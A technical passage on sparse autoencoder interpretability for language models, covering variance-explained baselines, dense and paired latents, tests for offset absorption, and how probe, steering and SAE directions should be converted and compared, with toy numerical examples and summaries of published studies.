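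Even with the correct baseline, massive activations in the sample can make the variance explained misleadingly high. Suppose an SAE outputs (100, 0, 0) on every token, except that its one useful latent adds 2,000 to the noise coordinate on first tokens. In the toy data with first tokens, this SAE explains 99.9% of the variance even though its output is the same for every ordinary token. The evaluation therefore needs the same token filter as the training data, and the mean in the formula should be computed over the remaining tokens.

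Outlier coordinates also inflate explained variance. On ordinary toy tokens, an SAE that reproduces only the large coordinate explains 25/28, or 89%, of the variance. Averaging the explained variance of each coordinate gives 33%. This average weights a coordinate of pure noise as heavily as any other, so it is not a better summary by itself, but a large gap between the two numbers shows that a few coordinates dominate the result.

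The choice of baseline matters in the same way when an SAE is judged by its effect on the model's predictions. Setting the activations to zero raises the model's prediction loss, and a common score is the share of this increase that is avoided by using the SAE's reconstructions instead. Bricken and colleagues warned that this score probably overestimates quality, because a model with zeroed activations may be an especially bad baseline. Gao and colleagues point out that zeroing the residual stream causes a very high loss, so even a poor SAE scores well. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

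## Dense and always-on latents in sparse autoencoders

An SAE represents each token with a few latents out of many thousands, so most latents should be inactive on almost every token. Yet trained SAEs usually contain some *dense* latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, and occasionally *always-on* latents, which are active on nearly all of them. An obvious possible cause is the offset, which every activation contains. But a latent can also be dense because the model represents certain information at nearly every token, such as the token's position in the text.

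### When a constant needs a latent

The decoder bias can supply a constant offset without adding to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a latent is active on every token and its value never falls below m. Subtracting m from its value on every token and adding m times its decoder direction to the bias leaves every reconstruction unchanged. With an L1 penalty of coefficient λ, this reduces the loss by λm. An always-on latent in an L1 SAE therefore suggests that the decoder bias is missing or badly fitted.

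A latent may still be necessary if activations vary along the offset direction from token to token. For example, the large coordinate in the toy data has mean 100 and standard deviation 5. The table compares three ways to reproduce it almost exactly.

| Arrangement | Decoder bias | Average sum of latents | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, no bias | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| One latent, bias near the lowest values | 85 | 15 | 1 |
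| Two opposite latents, bias at the median | 100 | 4 | 1 |

With a bias of 100, two latents are needed because latents cannot be negative. A latent with direction (1, 0, 0) can raise the coordinate above 100, and a second with direction (−1, 0, 0) can lower it below 100. Each is active on half of the tokens. The L1 penalty is λ times the average sum of latents, so it strongly favours this pair.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) solves this problem for any one-dimensional variable under an L1 penalty. Two latents are always enough for the best solution, even if some tokens form a distant cluster. When λ is small, the best solution is a single latent if the variable takes its lowest value on more than half of the tokens, and a pair of opposite latents otherwise.

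The threshold of one half comes from the position of the bias. Moving the bias a small distance towards a latent's side reduces the activation needed by that distance on every token where the latent is active, and increases it by at most the same distance on each other token. The move therefore lowers the penalty as long as the latent is active on more than half of the tokens, and the bias ends up at the median. In many dimensions and for λ close to zero, the best bias is the geometric median, which Bricken and colleagues had used as a starting value.

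If latents could be negative, one latent could represent two opposite features. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data made of pairs of opposite features that never occur together. An ordinary SAE learned one decoder direction per feature, while an SAE with signed latents learned one direction per pair and used the sign to tell the two features apart.

### Dense latents under L0 and TopK

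All three arrangements in the table have one active latent per token, so an L0 penalty is nearly the same for all of them. Lowering an always-on latent by m no longer reduces the penalty unless the latent then becomes inactive on some tokens.

The pair keeps a small advantage over the always-on latent because both of its latents can be inactive on tokens close to the bias. With an L0 penalty of λ = 4, using a latent lowers the loss only if the large coordinate is more than 2 away from 100. Each latent in the pair is then active on about 34% of tokens, and the loss for this coordinate falls from 4 to 3.2. Under an L1 penalty, replacing the always-on latent with the pair cuts the penalty by 96%.

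The training loss of a TopK SAE doesn't directly penalize a dense latent, but the latent takes one of the k places whenever it is active. It therefore tends to be active only on tokens where its value is large enough to outrank other latents. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. In every SAE they examined, the two densest latents tracked position. One was active on about 40% of tokens, and more so later in the text. The other was active on about 35%, and more so earlier in the text, excluding the first position. Both would apparently have been active more often if TopK had not removed their lower values.

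The third densest latent was active on about 30% of tokens, but its activation was between 14.6 and 14.8 only at the first token and was mostly much smaller elsewhere. Density alone can therefore be misleading, because a latent may have one clear role on a few tokens and be weakly active on many others.

A TopK SAE can have a lower error when its latents carry the offset than when its bias does. An SAE with two latents and k = 1 shows this on the toy data. If the bias is at the mean, two latents pointing in opposite directions reproduce the large coordinate and ignore the other two, which leaves a squared error of 3. If the bias is zero and the latents point along (100, 1.17, 0) and (100, −1.17, 0), the active latent supplies the large coordinate and an estimate of the class coordinate, and the error drops to about 1.6. Each latent is active on half of the tokens, so it supplies half of the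 offset on average over all tokens. Real SAEs have far more latents and a larger k, so the example shows only that such an advantage is possible.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that 10.18% of latents were active on more than 90% of tokens in the most extreme SAE it examined, a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model. On average, at least 9% of that SAE's latents were therefore active on each token, so its activations were not very sparse. Offset absorption could plausibly explain some of these dense latents, but firing rates alone cannot confirm it.

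The rate also depends on the cutoff for counting a latent as active, which was 0.01 in that case. A ReLU latent can be slightly positive when its feature is absent, which makes it look denser than the feature is. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) uses this problem to motivate JumpReLU's threshold.

### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) investigated whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each size, they found the subspace spanned by the dense latents, zeroed the activations' component in that subspace, and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

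New SAEs trained after the dense subspace was removed had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in other directions. Longer training did not eliminate dense latents, and their number stabilized within about the first 100,000 steps.

The result is good evidence that dense latents respond to something in the activations, but it doesn't show whether that is an offset or a varying signal, because setting a component to zero removes both. In the toy data, deleting the large coordinate would eliminate either an always-on latent that supplies the constant 100 or a pair of latents that tracks variation around 100. Replacing x with x − P(x − μ), where P projects onto the dense subspace, would remove only the variation. If dense latents reappeared after that, the constant would be causing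 them.

The control also leaves open whether density matters separately from variance. Dense latents probably account for more variance than an equal number of rarely active ones, so removing them changes the data more. A control subspace with the same variance would separate the two effects.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper on the same question, found that dense latents spanned much the same subspace across training runs with different random starting points, although the individual latents changed. Many different sets of directions can span the same subspace, and a sparsity penalty does little to favor one set when all the latents involved are active most of the time. An uninterpretable dense latent may therefore be a mixture of two interpretable signals.

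### Opposite pairs

To measure how often dense latents form opposite pairs, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = maxⱼ cos(Eᵢ, Eⱼ) · cos(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)

Eᵢ and Dᵢ are the latent's encoder and decoder directions, and j runs over all other latents. If two latents' encoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.95 and their decoder directions have one of −0.98, each latent scores at least 0.93. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, because both cosines would be close to 1. However, the researchers found that scores near 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1.

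The score rose strongly with density. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The same trend appeared in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and in JumpReLU SAEs for two layers of Gemma 2 2B.

This pattern is expected if the latents represent signals that vary on both sides of a well-placed bias. A latent that only fills in a missing constant would not need a latent pointing the opposite way, since the constant always has the same sign. It would also be active on nearly every token, whereas the dense latents that prompted the study were active on 10% to 50% of tokens. The absence of near-duplicates is evidence against the arrangement in the TopK example, where two latents with almost the same direction share the offset. So offset absorption is probably not the main source of dense latents in these SAEs, though it could still account for a few.

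We learn little about the model from the pairing, because any dense variable would produce an opposite pair in an SAE whose latents cannot be negative. Gao and colleagues found that the less dense latent in a pair always seemed uninterpretable, perhaps because it marks the absence of something. It is therefore better to study the two together, by subtracting one latent's value from the other's.

### What dense latents represent

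Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used automated tests to sort the dense latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs into six classes. These SAEs have about 16,000 latents per layer.

| Class | Activity of the latents | Typical layers |
|---|---|---|
| Position | changes with distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text in all layers |
| Meaningful words | distinguishes nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words | early |
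| Context-binding | marks long stretches of text about one topic, with different topics in different texts | middle |
| Nullspace | lies in directions with little direct effect on the predicted word | late |
| Alphabet | promotes or suppresses next tokens that start with a certain letter | last |
| Principal component | follows the direction of greatest variance | several |

It makes sense for a model to store position at every token, since the length of the sentence so far, for example, helps predict a period. The researchers ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and correlated each dense latent with the distance from the last period, the last line break and the beginning of the text. They classed a latent as a position latent if the rank correlation was above 0.4 in magnitude. One paragraph latent did not respond to line breaks added mid-paragraph as if they were paragraph breaks,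 so it seemed to track real paragraphs.

Context-binding latents appear to track different topics in different texts. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. To test whether such pairs affected the model, the researchers steered text generation towards each latent and had a language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the best-performing pairs, 2% to 5% of judgements were "unclear" when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The pairs may therefore act as slots that hold whatever topic is current, but they could also represent an abstract property that nobody has managed to describe.

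Nullspace latents affect how confident the model is. They write along directions that barely affect the word scores when the final activation is multiplied by the unembedding matrix, so they favour no particular word. But they make the activation longer, so the final RMSNorm shrinks its other components more, which brings the scores closer together. In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents had more than a fifth of their encoder weight in the ten weakest directions, but 75% of those were dense, making up 40% of the layer's dense latents. The combined activity of one pair of nullspace latents correlated strongly with prediction uncertainty. Removing the pair's direction made the model more confident, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the RMSNorm divisor fixed.

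In the same layer, 114 latents passed the test for the alphabet class, and 21 of them were dense. One of the 21 promoted tokens that start with R and was active on 16% of tokens. The 21 were about a fifth of the dense latents, so there were about 105 dense latents in total. Each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so on average at least ten are active per token.

The researchers acknowledge that their tests leave more than half of the dense latents unexplained, and they suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features. They identified the classes in one model, using one SAE size and sparsity setting per layer, although they found the pairing more widely.

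### The first principal component is not the offset

The principal-component class is not evidence of offset absorption, although it is easily mistaken for it. One pair of latents with opposite directions consistently had a cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first principal component. Changing the number of latents or the sparsity did not remove this pair or add many similar latents. Other dense latents had little of their length along the first component, or even along the first five together, so dense latents do not just copy the directions with the most variance.

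Principal components describe variation around the mean. In the toy data, the first one coincides with the offset because the large coordinate has both the largest mean and the largest variance. If that coordinate were exactly 100 on every token, the offset would be the same, but the first principal component would be the class coordinate, which is perpendicular to the offset. The pair in Gemma therefore shows that an SAE uses two latents for the largest variation, but it doesn't show that latents supply the mean.

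Computing the components without first centering the data removes the distinction. The leading direction of the raw toy data is the offset, so a latent aligned with it could be either an always-on latent or one of a pair.

### Penalizing dense latents

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind treated dense latents as a possible defect in a 2025 research update. They had noticed that both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs develop latents that are active on many tokens and often seem uninterpretable. They traced this to the L0 penalty. Let fᵢ be the fraction of tokens on which latent i is active. Averaged over a batch, the penalty is

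λ Σ fᵢ

so one latent active on 50% of tokens costs as much as fifty latents active on 1% each. The researchers added a quadratic term, which one can write as

λ Σ (fᵢ + fᵢ²/f₀)

Here f₀ is the frequency above which the quadratic term dominates. With f₀ = 0.1, the penalty is 3λ for the dense latent and 0.55λ for the fifty sparse ones together.

The SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty nearly eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution about the same. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary L0 penalty at equal sparsity, but compared well with TopK SAEs.

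To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model explain each latent and then use the explanation to predict the latent's activity on other text. The plain average over latents showed no clear benefit from the new penalty. But an SAE could score well on this average even if thousands of its latents each detected one pair of adjacent tokens and a small group of uninterpretable dense latents did all the reconstruction. The researchers therefore weighted each latent by how often it was active. By this measure, the new penalty mostly did better than the ordinary one, though another architecture, the Gated SAE, seemed best when few latents were active. In all the SAEs, denser latents tended to be less interpretable.

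The researchers doubted whether the penalty was an improvement. They had not tested the SAEs on practical tasks, and some dense latents might represent real directions that nobody can interpret yet. The penalty might also just split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. A reader similarly objected in the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* that if dense latents are the axes of a dense subspace, splitting them could take the SAE further from the model's own features even as interpretability scores improve. The researchers replied that this was quite plausible.

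Such a split could happen in the toy data. Suppose a latent is active on the 34% of tokens whose large coordinate is well above 100. An SAE could replace it with two latents, one for those tokens in class A and one for those in class B, each active on 17% of all tokens. With f₀ = 0.1, this lowers the penalty from 1.50λ to 0.92λ, although the large coordinate and the class are unrelated.

Google nevertheless used a form of this penalty in its next collection. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes training all the models with a frequency penalty, and McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version eliminated latents active on more than 10% of tokens. If Gemma 3 has dense signals like those in Gemma 2, these SAEs must either spread them over several latents or leave them in the reconstruction error. A search for one latent that tracks position in Gemma 3 could therefore fail even if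 the model has a single direction for position. These SAEs also have no always-on latent to carry the offset, so the decoder bias has to supply most of it.

### Evidence that some density is appropriate

Some concepts are so common that an accurate latent for them would have to be dense. Prepositions and conjunctions, for example, make up well over a tenth of English text. The release notes for *a bunch of matryoshka saes* describe a dense latent in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that responds, very noisily, to prepositions and subordinating conjunctions.

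Matryoshka SAEs train the first latents to reconstruct the activations without the later ones, which encourages the first latents to represent broad concepts. In ordinary SAEs, a broad latent often doesn't fire on inputs that a narrower latent covers. For example, a latent for words starting with S might be inactive on "short" because a narrower latent fires instead. According to the release notes, Matryoshka SAEs should therefore have more meaningful dense latents. Gemma Scope 2 combines a Matryoshka loss, which favours broad latents, with the frequency penalty, which suppresses the broadest ones.

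In 2025, Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic examined the ten densest latents of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the output of the model's feed-forward blocks instead of reconstructing its own input. Chen and Batson found plausible interpretations for six, mostly related to grammar and tokenization, such as content words, newlines, commas, and places where a sentence could end.

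Chen and Batson were surprised that these latents survived in such a large dictionary, because they expected dense latents to split into sparser ones. Dorrell's theory gives a reason to expect this splitting. If a toy token deviates from the bias by 5 in one direction and 1 in a perpendicular one, two separate latents need activations that sum to 6, while one latent pointing straight at the token needs an activation of only 5.1. An L1 SAE with unlimited latents would therefore give each direction in which tokens deviate its own latent. The survival of dense latents suggests that they are useful on enough tokens to be worth keeping, but the theory does not cover transcoders, so the comparison is loose.

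Chen and Batson found no opposite pairs. The two latents with the most complementary meanings, for places where a sentence is likely or unlikely to end, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. They point out that opposite representations in an SAE need not correspond to opposite effects in a transcoder. Their interpretations are best guesses from ten latents, and they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. Still, the results suggest that not all dense latents are noise.

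### Tests for offset absorption

If latents supply part of the offset, one can measure how much. At the end of training, the average reconstruction should equal the mean activation μ, because otherwise a change in the decoder bias d would still reduce the squared error. With h̄ᵢ for the average value of latent i over all tokens, this means

μ = d + Σ h̄ᵢDᵢ

The fraction of the offset that latent i supplies is therefore h̄ᵢ(Dᵢ·μ)/‖μ‖². The bias supplies d·μ/‖μ‖², and the fractions for the bias and all the latents add up to 1. The next table gives this fraction and three other measures for latents from the toy data. "Lost by averaging" is the squared error from replacing the latent with its average value, as a percentage of the squared error from setting it to zero.

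| Latent | Cosine with the mean | Share of the offset | Correlation with the component along the mean | Lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on, no decoder bias | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.25% |
| One of two that share the offset, by class | 1 | 50% | 0.05 | 50% |
| Upper half of a pair along the offset | 1 | 2% | 0.86 | 68% |
| Upper half of a pair along the noise coordinate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68% |

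*Cosine similarity with the mean* is the test that needs the least computation, but a high value has several possible causes. The first three latents all point along the offset, but one of them supplies almost none of it. A low value is more informative, because a latent perpendicular to the mean cannot supply any of the offset. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude.

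Sun, Stolfo and colleagues nearly ran this test. They plotted the absolute cosine similarity between each decoder direction and the SAE's decoder bias, and found a group of dense latents aligned with the bias. These are the best candidates for offset absorption in Gemma Scope. But a pair of latents that tracks variation along the offset would look the same in this plot, because the absolute value hides whether the two point in opposite directions. The decoder bias can also differ from the mean, especially if latents supply part of the offset. Weighting each latent by its average value, as in the formula above, would show how much these latents contribute to the offset.

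*Correlation with the component along the mean* distinguishes the two latents that share the offset, whose activity depends on class, from the pair, whose activity depends on the amount along the offset. It cannot identify an always-on latent, whose activity follows the same amount plus a constant of 100. Identifying one requires comparing the latent's average activity with its standard deviation. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measured a different relationship, the correlation between position in the text and the component along each latent's own direction.

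Replacing a latent's activation with its average removes its variation and keeps its constant part. If the reconstruction and the model's predictions barely change, the latent was acting as a bias. If they get much worse, its variation matters. Latents that share the offset should be replaced together, because replacing only some of them may give a token one and a half times the offset or only half of it.

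The entropy experiment on nullspace latents was similar, except that it set the component along each latent's direction to the decoder bias's value instead of the latent's average. If these values differ, the replacement also shifts every token by a constant, which could cause part of the change in confidence. The correlation between the pair's activity and the model's uncertainty is stronger evidence of a real signal, because a constant cannot correlate with uncertainty.

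*Retraining on centered data* tests whether a badly fitted bias caused the latent. Centering doesn't change what an SAE with both biases can represent, so dense latents that reflect real variation should reappear. Always-on latents that compensated for a bias that was still too small should disappear. Individual dense latents vary between random initializations, so the comparison should use the number of dense latents and the subspace they span, over several runs.

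Sun, Stolfo and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this, but they removed the dense subspace rather than the mean. Sarawatula and Klindt gave their whitened SAEs centered activations, but compared benchmark scores rather than the number of dense latents.

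## Comparing directions from probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe's weight vector, a steering vector, and the encoder and decoder directions of an SAE latent all have as many coordinates as the activation, so researchers compare them and often use one in place of another. This can go wrong if the directions come from activations that were preprocessed differently, or because some of the directions measure an activation while others change it.

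### Converting a direction to raw activations

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on standardized activations, zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ. The score is the sum of wᵢzᵢ, so the weight on the raw coordinate xᵢ is wᵢ/σᵢ. A displacement converts the other way, because moving zᵢ by δᵢ requires moving xᵢ by σᵢδᵢ. The standard deviations cancel when a converted probe reads a converted displacement, so the score changes by the same amount in both coordinate systems:

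Σ (wᵢ/σᵢ)(σᵢδᵢ) = Σ wᵢδᵢ

| Preprocessing | Weights for raw activations | Displacement for raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Centering | w | δ |
| Scalar normalization, x/c | w/c | cδ |
| Standardization | wᵢ/σᵢ | σᵢδᵢ |
| Whitening, M(x − μ) | Mᵀw | M⁻¹δ |
| Per-token normalization | w/‖x‖, different for each token | ‖x‖δ, different for each token |

Centering and scalar normalization don't change the direction of a probe's weights or a steering vector, so mistakes arise mainly with standardization and whitening. When converted between normalized and raw activations, an SAE's encoder directions transform like probe weights, and its decoder directions transform like steering vectors. A probe is therefore best compared with a latent's encoder direction, and a steering vector with the latent's decoder direction.

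With 25 toy examples per class, a typical difference of means in standardized coordinates is (0.28, 1.41, 0). Dividing it by the standard deviations gives the raw probe weights (0.057, 1, 0), the probe that was right 83% of the time. Multiplying it by the standard deviations gives the raw displacement (1.41, 2, 0), which is the ordinary contrastive vector. These two raw directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.85, although they come from the same vector. Accuracy drops to 76% if we apply (0.28, 1.41, 0) to raw activations as a probe without converting it, and to 61% if we multiply by the standard deviations instead of dividing. Dividing a displacement instead of multiplying it makes the push too small by a factor of σᵢ², which is 25 in the large coordinate.

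### Filters and patterns

Even with the right conversion, a direction that classifies well may steer badly. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they read classifier weights as maps of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a *pattern*, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement channel.

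In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second channel removes the heartbeat. The pattern is (1, 0), because the second channel contains none of the brain signal. In another example, two classes differ only in the first channel, but noise is correlated across the two channels. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The classifier's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

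The earlier probe with weights (1, −0.9) is such a filter, for two classes whose means differ by (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the mean activation of the lower class gives the mean of the other class, whereas adding (1, −0.9) gives a point 0.9 below that mean in the second coordinate. Such a point is rare in either class because the two coordinates normally rise and fall together.

Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern for a single score is proportional to

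a = Σₓw

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the data. Each entry is the covariance between one coordinate and the score. For the fully covariance-corrected probe, this gives back the difference between the class means. In whitened coordinates Σₓ is the identity matrix, so the same vector is both filter and pattern, and the two separate only when one converts back to raw activations.

The formula requires centered data. Replacing the covariance with the average of the raw products xᵢxⱼ adds the term (μ·w)μ to the result. For the toy probe (0.057, 1, 0), the correct pattern is about (1.4, 2, 0), but the uncentered version is about (570, 2, 0), which is almost entirely the offset.

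Later work applied the distinction to concept activation vectors, which are directions for concepts inside neural networks. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that classifier weights predict concepts accurately but estimate their direction poorly. It also found that patterns were better for measuring a model's sensitivity to a concept and for correcting shortcuts the model had learned from flawed data. Like a contrastive vector, a pattern still includes anything correlated with the concept in the data. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses patterns throughout and separates correlated concepts in a further step.

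### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many kinds of direction on both concept detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 144 training examples per concept. For detection, each method had to tell texts with the concept from texts without it, including texts that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model scored the output from 0 to 2.

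| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means and the probe did equally well at detection, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering, and it was ahead at all four layers. Similarly, choosing the SAE latent that best detected the concept in the training data raised detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

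These results fit the account of filters and patterns, but the offset could also have contributed to the gap. The probe has no intercept, so with a large offset and equal numbers of positive and negative examples, training favours weights nearly perpendicular to the offset, which make the scores average about zero. If the classes differ partly along the offset, the probe direction omits that part of the difference, while the difference of means includes it.

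The offset also affects the steering strength, which was a chosen factor times the direction's highest score on the detection data. In the toy data, the offset alone gives a score of 58 along the contrastive vector (1.41, 2, 0), scaled to unit length, and 5.7 along the probe (0.057, 1, 0). The same factor would therefore push about ten times as far along the contrastive vector. Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors for each concept and chose the best on separate prompts, so this difference matters only if the useful strengths fell outside the range they tried.

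The training data are also confounded because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model wrote the negative ones, so every direction could partly encode which model wrote the text. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, which suggests that detection was fairly easy and a poor test of whether a direction represents the concept itself.

### The same comparison at equal side effects

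Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, avoided the problems with intercepts and strength. They did not train probes, but computed directions from a formula in the section on probes,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

A small λ gives the covariance-corrected probe, and a large λ gives the difference of means. Every direction was scaled to unit length, and steering effects were compared with each direction's strength set so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

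The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe directions. The two kinds of direction also differed when the texts for probing and steering matched. This is stronger evidence than AxBench that probing and steering call for different directions, though it covers only two concepts.

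For sentiment, an intermediate λ steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but the advantage shrank or disappeared with matched texts. Sampling error might explain part of this advantage. In the toy data, λ = 1 turns the noisy estimate (1.41, 2, 0) into (0.054, 1, 0), which points in almost exactly the right direction. If the class means truly differed in a high-variance coordinate, the same correction would remove part of the signal.

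Sadeghi and Becker expressed λ as a multiple of the average variance per coordinate within a class, because this average was about 0.01 in the Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma.

The researchers also transferred directions between models, using the general form of the conversion rules. They fitted a linear map with a constant from one model's activations to the other's on neutral text, and a second map in the reverse direction. They converted displacements with the first map, whose constant cancels, and probes with the transpose of the reverse map, because a probe's weights are applied to the new model's activations. Standardization is the special case in which the map rescales each coordinate separately. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the new model's own above-chance detection performance. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering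 effect than the probe did of its detection performance, but nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

### Cosine similarity between directions

A cosine similarity of 0.4 between two concept vectors may come from a shared representation or from the method used to compute the vectors. Suppose the toy data has a second concept that is unrelated to the class and separates its examples by 2 in the third coordinate. The cosine between its vector and the class vector should be zero.

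| Vectors | Raw cosine | After dividing by σᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw means, (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) | 0.9999 | 0.999 |
| Mean-centered with a reference mean 3% too low, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Contrastive with sampling error, (1.41, 2, 0) and (1.41, 0, 2) | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive from unlimited data, (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

Raw means look alike because both contain the offset, and rescaling the coordinates hardly helps. Mean-centered vectors also look alike if they share an error in the reference mean. Contrastive vectors don't contain the offset, but their sampling errors are concentrated in the outlier coordinate. The two vectors' errors are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, and opposite signs would make the cosine −0.33. Standardizing the coordinates nearly eliminates this problem. This means dividing each coordinate of a displacement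 by its standard deviation σᵢ, but multiplying a probe's raw weights by σᵢ.

Contrastive vectors that subtract the same reference class also resemble each other. If three class means are equally far apart, the vectors from one mean to the other two have a cosine of exactly 0.5, even if the classes are unrelated. The AxBench negatives came from a pool of instructions shared by all concepts, so cosine similarities between directions from such data need a baseline above zero.

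Subtracting the average from a set of steering vectors removes what they share, but it also changes the expected cosine between them. For K unrelated vectors of equal length, the expected cosine becomes about −1/(K − 1). If the set has only two vectors, their cosine after subtraction is always −1.

The usual baseline for the cosine between two directions is its standard deviation for random directions, which is 1/√d in d dimensions. Zeng and colleagues used this baseline to compare steering vectors from text with those from images. In UniAR, which has 4,096 dimensions, the baseline is 0.016, and the text and image vectors for five of the eight concepts had cosines between 0.14 and 0.60. The shared offset cannot explain this agreement, because it cancels in contrastive vectors.

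Outlier coordinates could still matter, because the 1/√d baseline assumes that all coordinates vary equally. If one of 4,096 coordinates has as much variance as all the others together, the cosine between two random deviations typically has a magnitude of about 0.34 instead of 0.016. A more realistic baseline uses the same activations but shuffles the class labels before computing each vector. Another baseline uses vectors for unrelated concepts, built with the same reference and the same number of examples, which also capture whatever the method adds to every vector. The cosine is best reported next to one of these baselines, in both raw and standardized coordinates, because a similarity that disappears after standardization depends on a few high-variance coordinates.

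Low similarity also needs a reference point, because noise limits how similar two estimates of the same direction can be. For most vectors in Zeng and colleagues' study, estimates from two random halves of the data had a cosine of at least 0.91. For a few image vectors in the other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, the cosine was as low as 0.45. By the split-half formula for steering vectors, such a vector would have a cosine of about 0.77 with a reliable text vector even if the true directions were identical. The text and image vectors for emotion had cosines of only 0.09 and 0.02 in these models, so noise alone cannot explain the difference.

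A vector can steer well even if it has a low cosine similarity to another vector for the same concept. In Emu3.5, the text vectors had almost no similarity to the image vectors for most concepts, yet they often steered images better. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares vectors computed for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but all seven types had a positive average effect and none was clearly best.

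### Passing a steering vector through an SAE

One way to interpret a steering vector is to feed it to an SAE and see which latents become active. But SAEs are trained on activations, which contain the offset that contrastive vectors lack. For example, suppose a toy SAE subtracts (100, 0, 0) before encoding. An ordinary token such as (104, 2, −1) becomes (4, 2, −1), but the steering vector (0, 2, 0) becomes (−100, 2, 0), which is 20 standard deviations below average in the first coordinate.

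If the SAE has a latent for low values of the large coordinate, that latent's value is about 100, compared with 2 for the class latent. The reconstruction could still be perfect, since the decoder bias adds the 100 back. But the list of active latents would be nearly the same as for a vector of zeros, and it would make the vector look as if it mainly concerned the large coordinate.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found this in a real model. They computed a contrastive vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in layer 14 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They took the activations at the answer letter in multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that showed corrigibility and one that did not. They then fed the vector to a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, of which an average of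 173 are active per token.

| Latent | Corrigibility vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

When the input is zero, the values can come only from the encoder bias. The same two latents, 4888 and 15603, also came first for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Ordinary activations have a strongly negative component along latent 4888's direction, and its positive bias cancels that component. A steering vector lacks the component, so the bias activates the latent.

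The steering vectors were also much shorter than activations, but scaling them up did not help. In the toy data, scaling (0, 2, 0) to length 100 gives (0, 100, 0), which becomes (−100, 100, 0) after the subtraction. The scaled vector still lacks the offset, and its class coordinate is now extreme.

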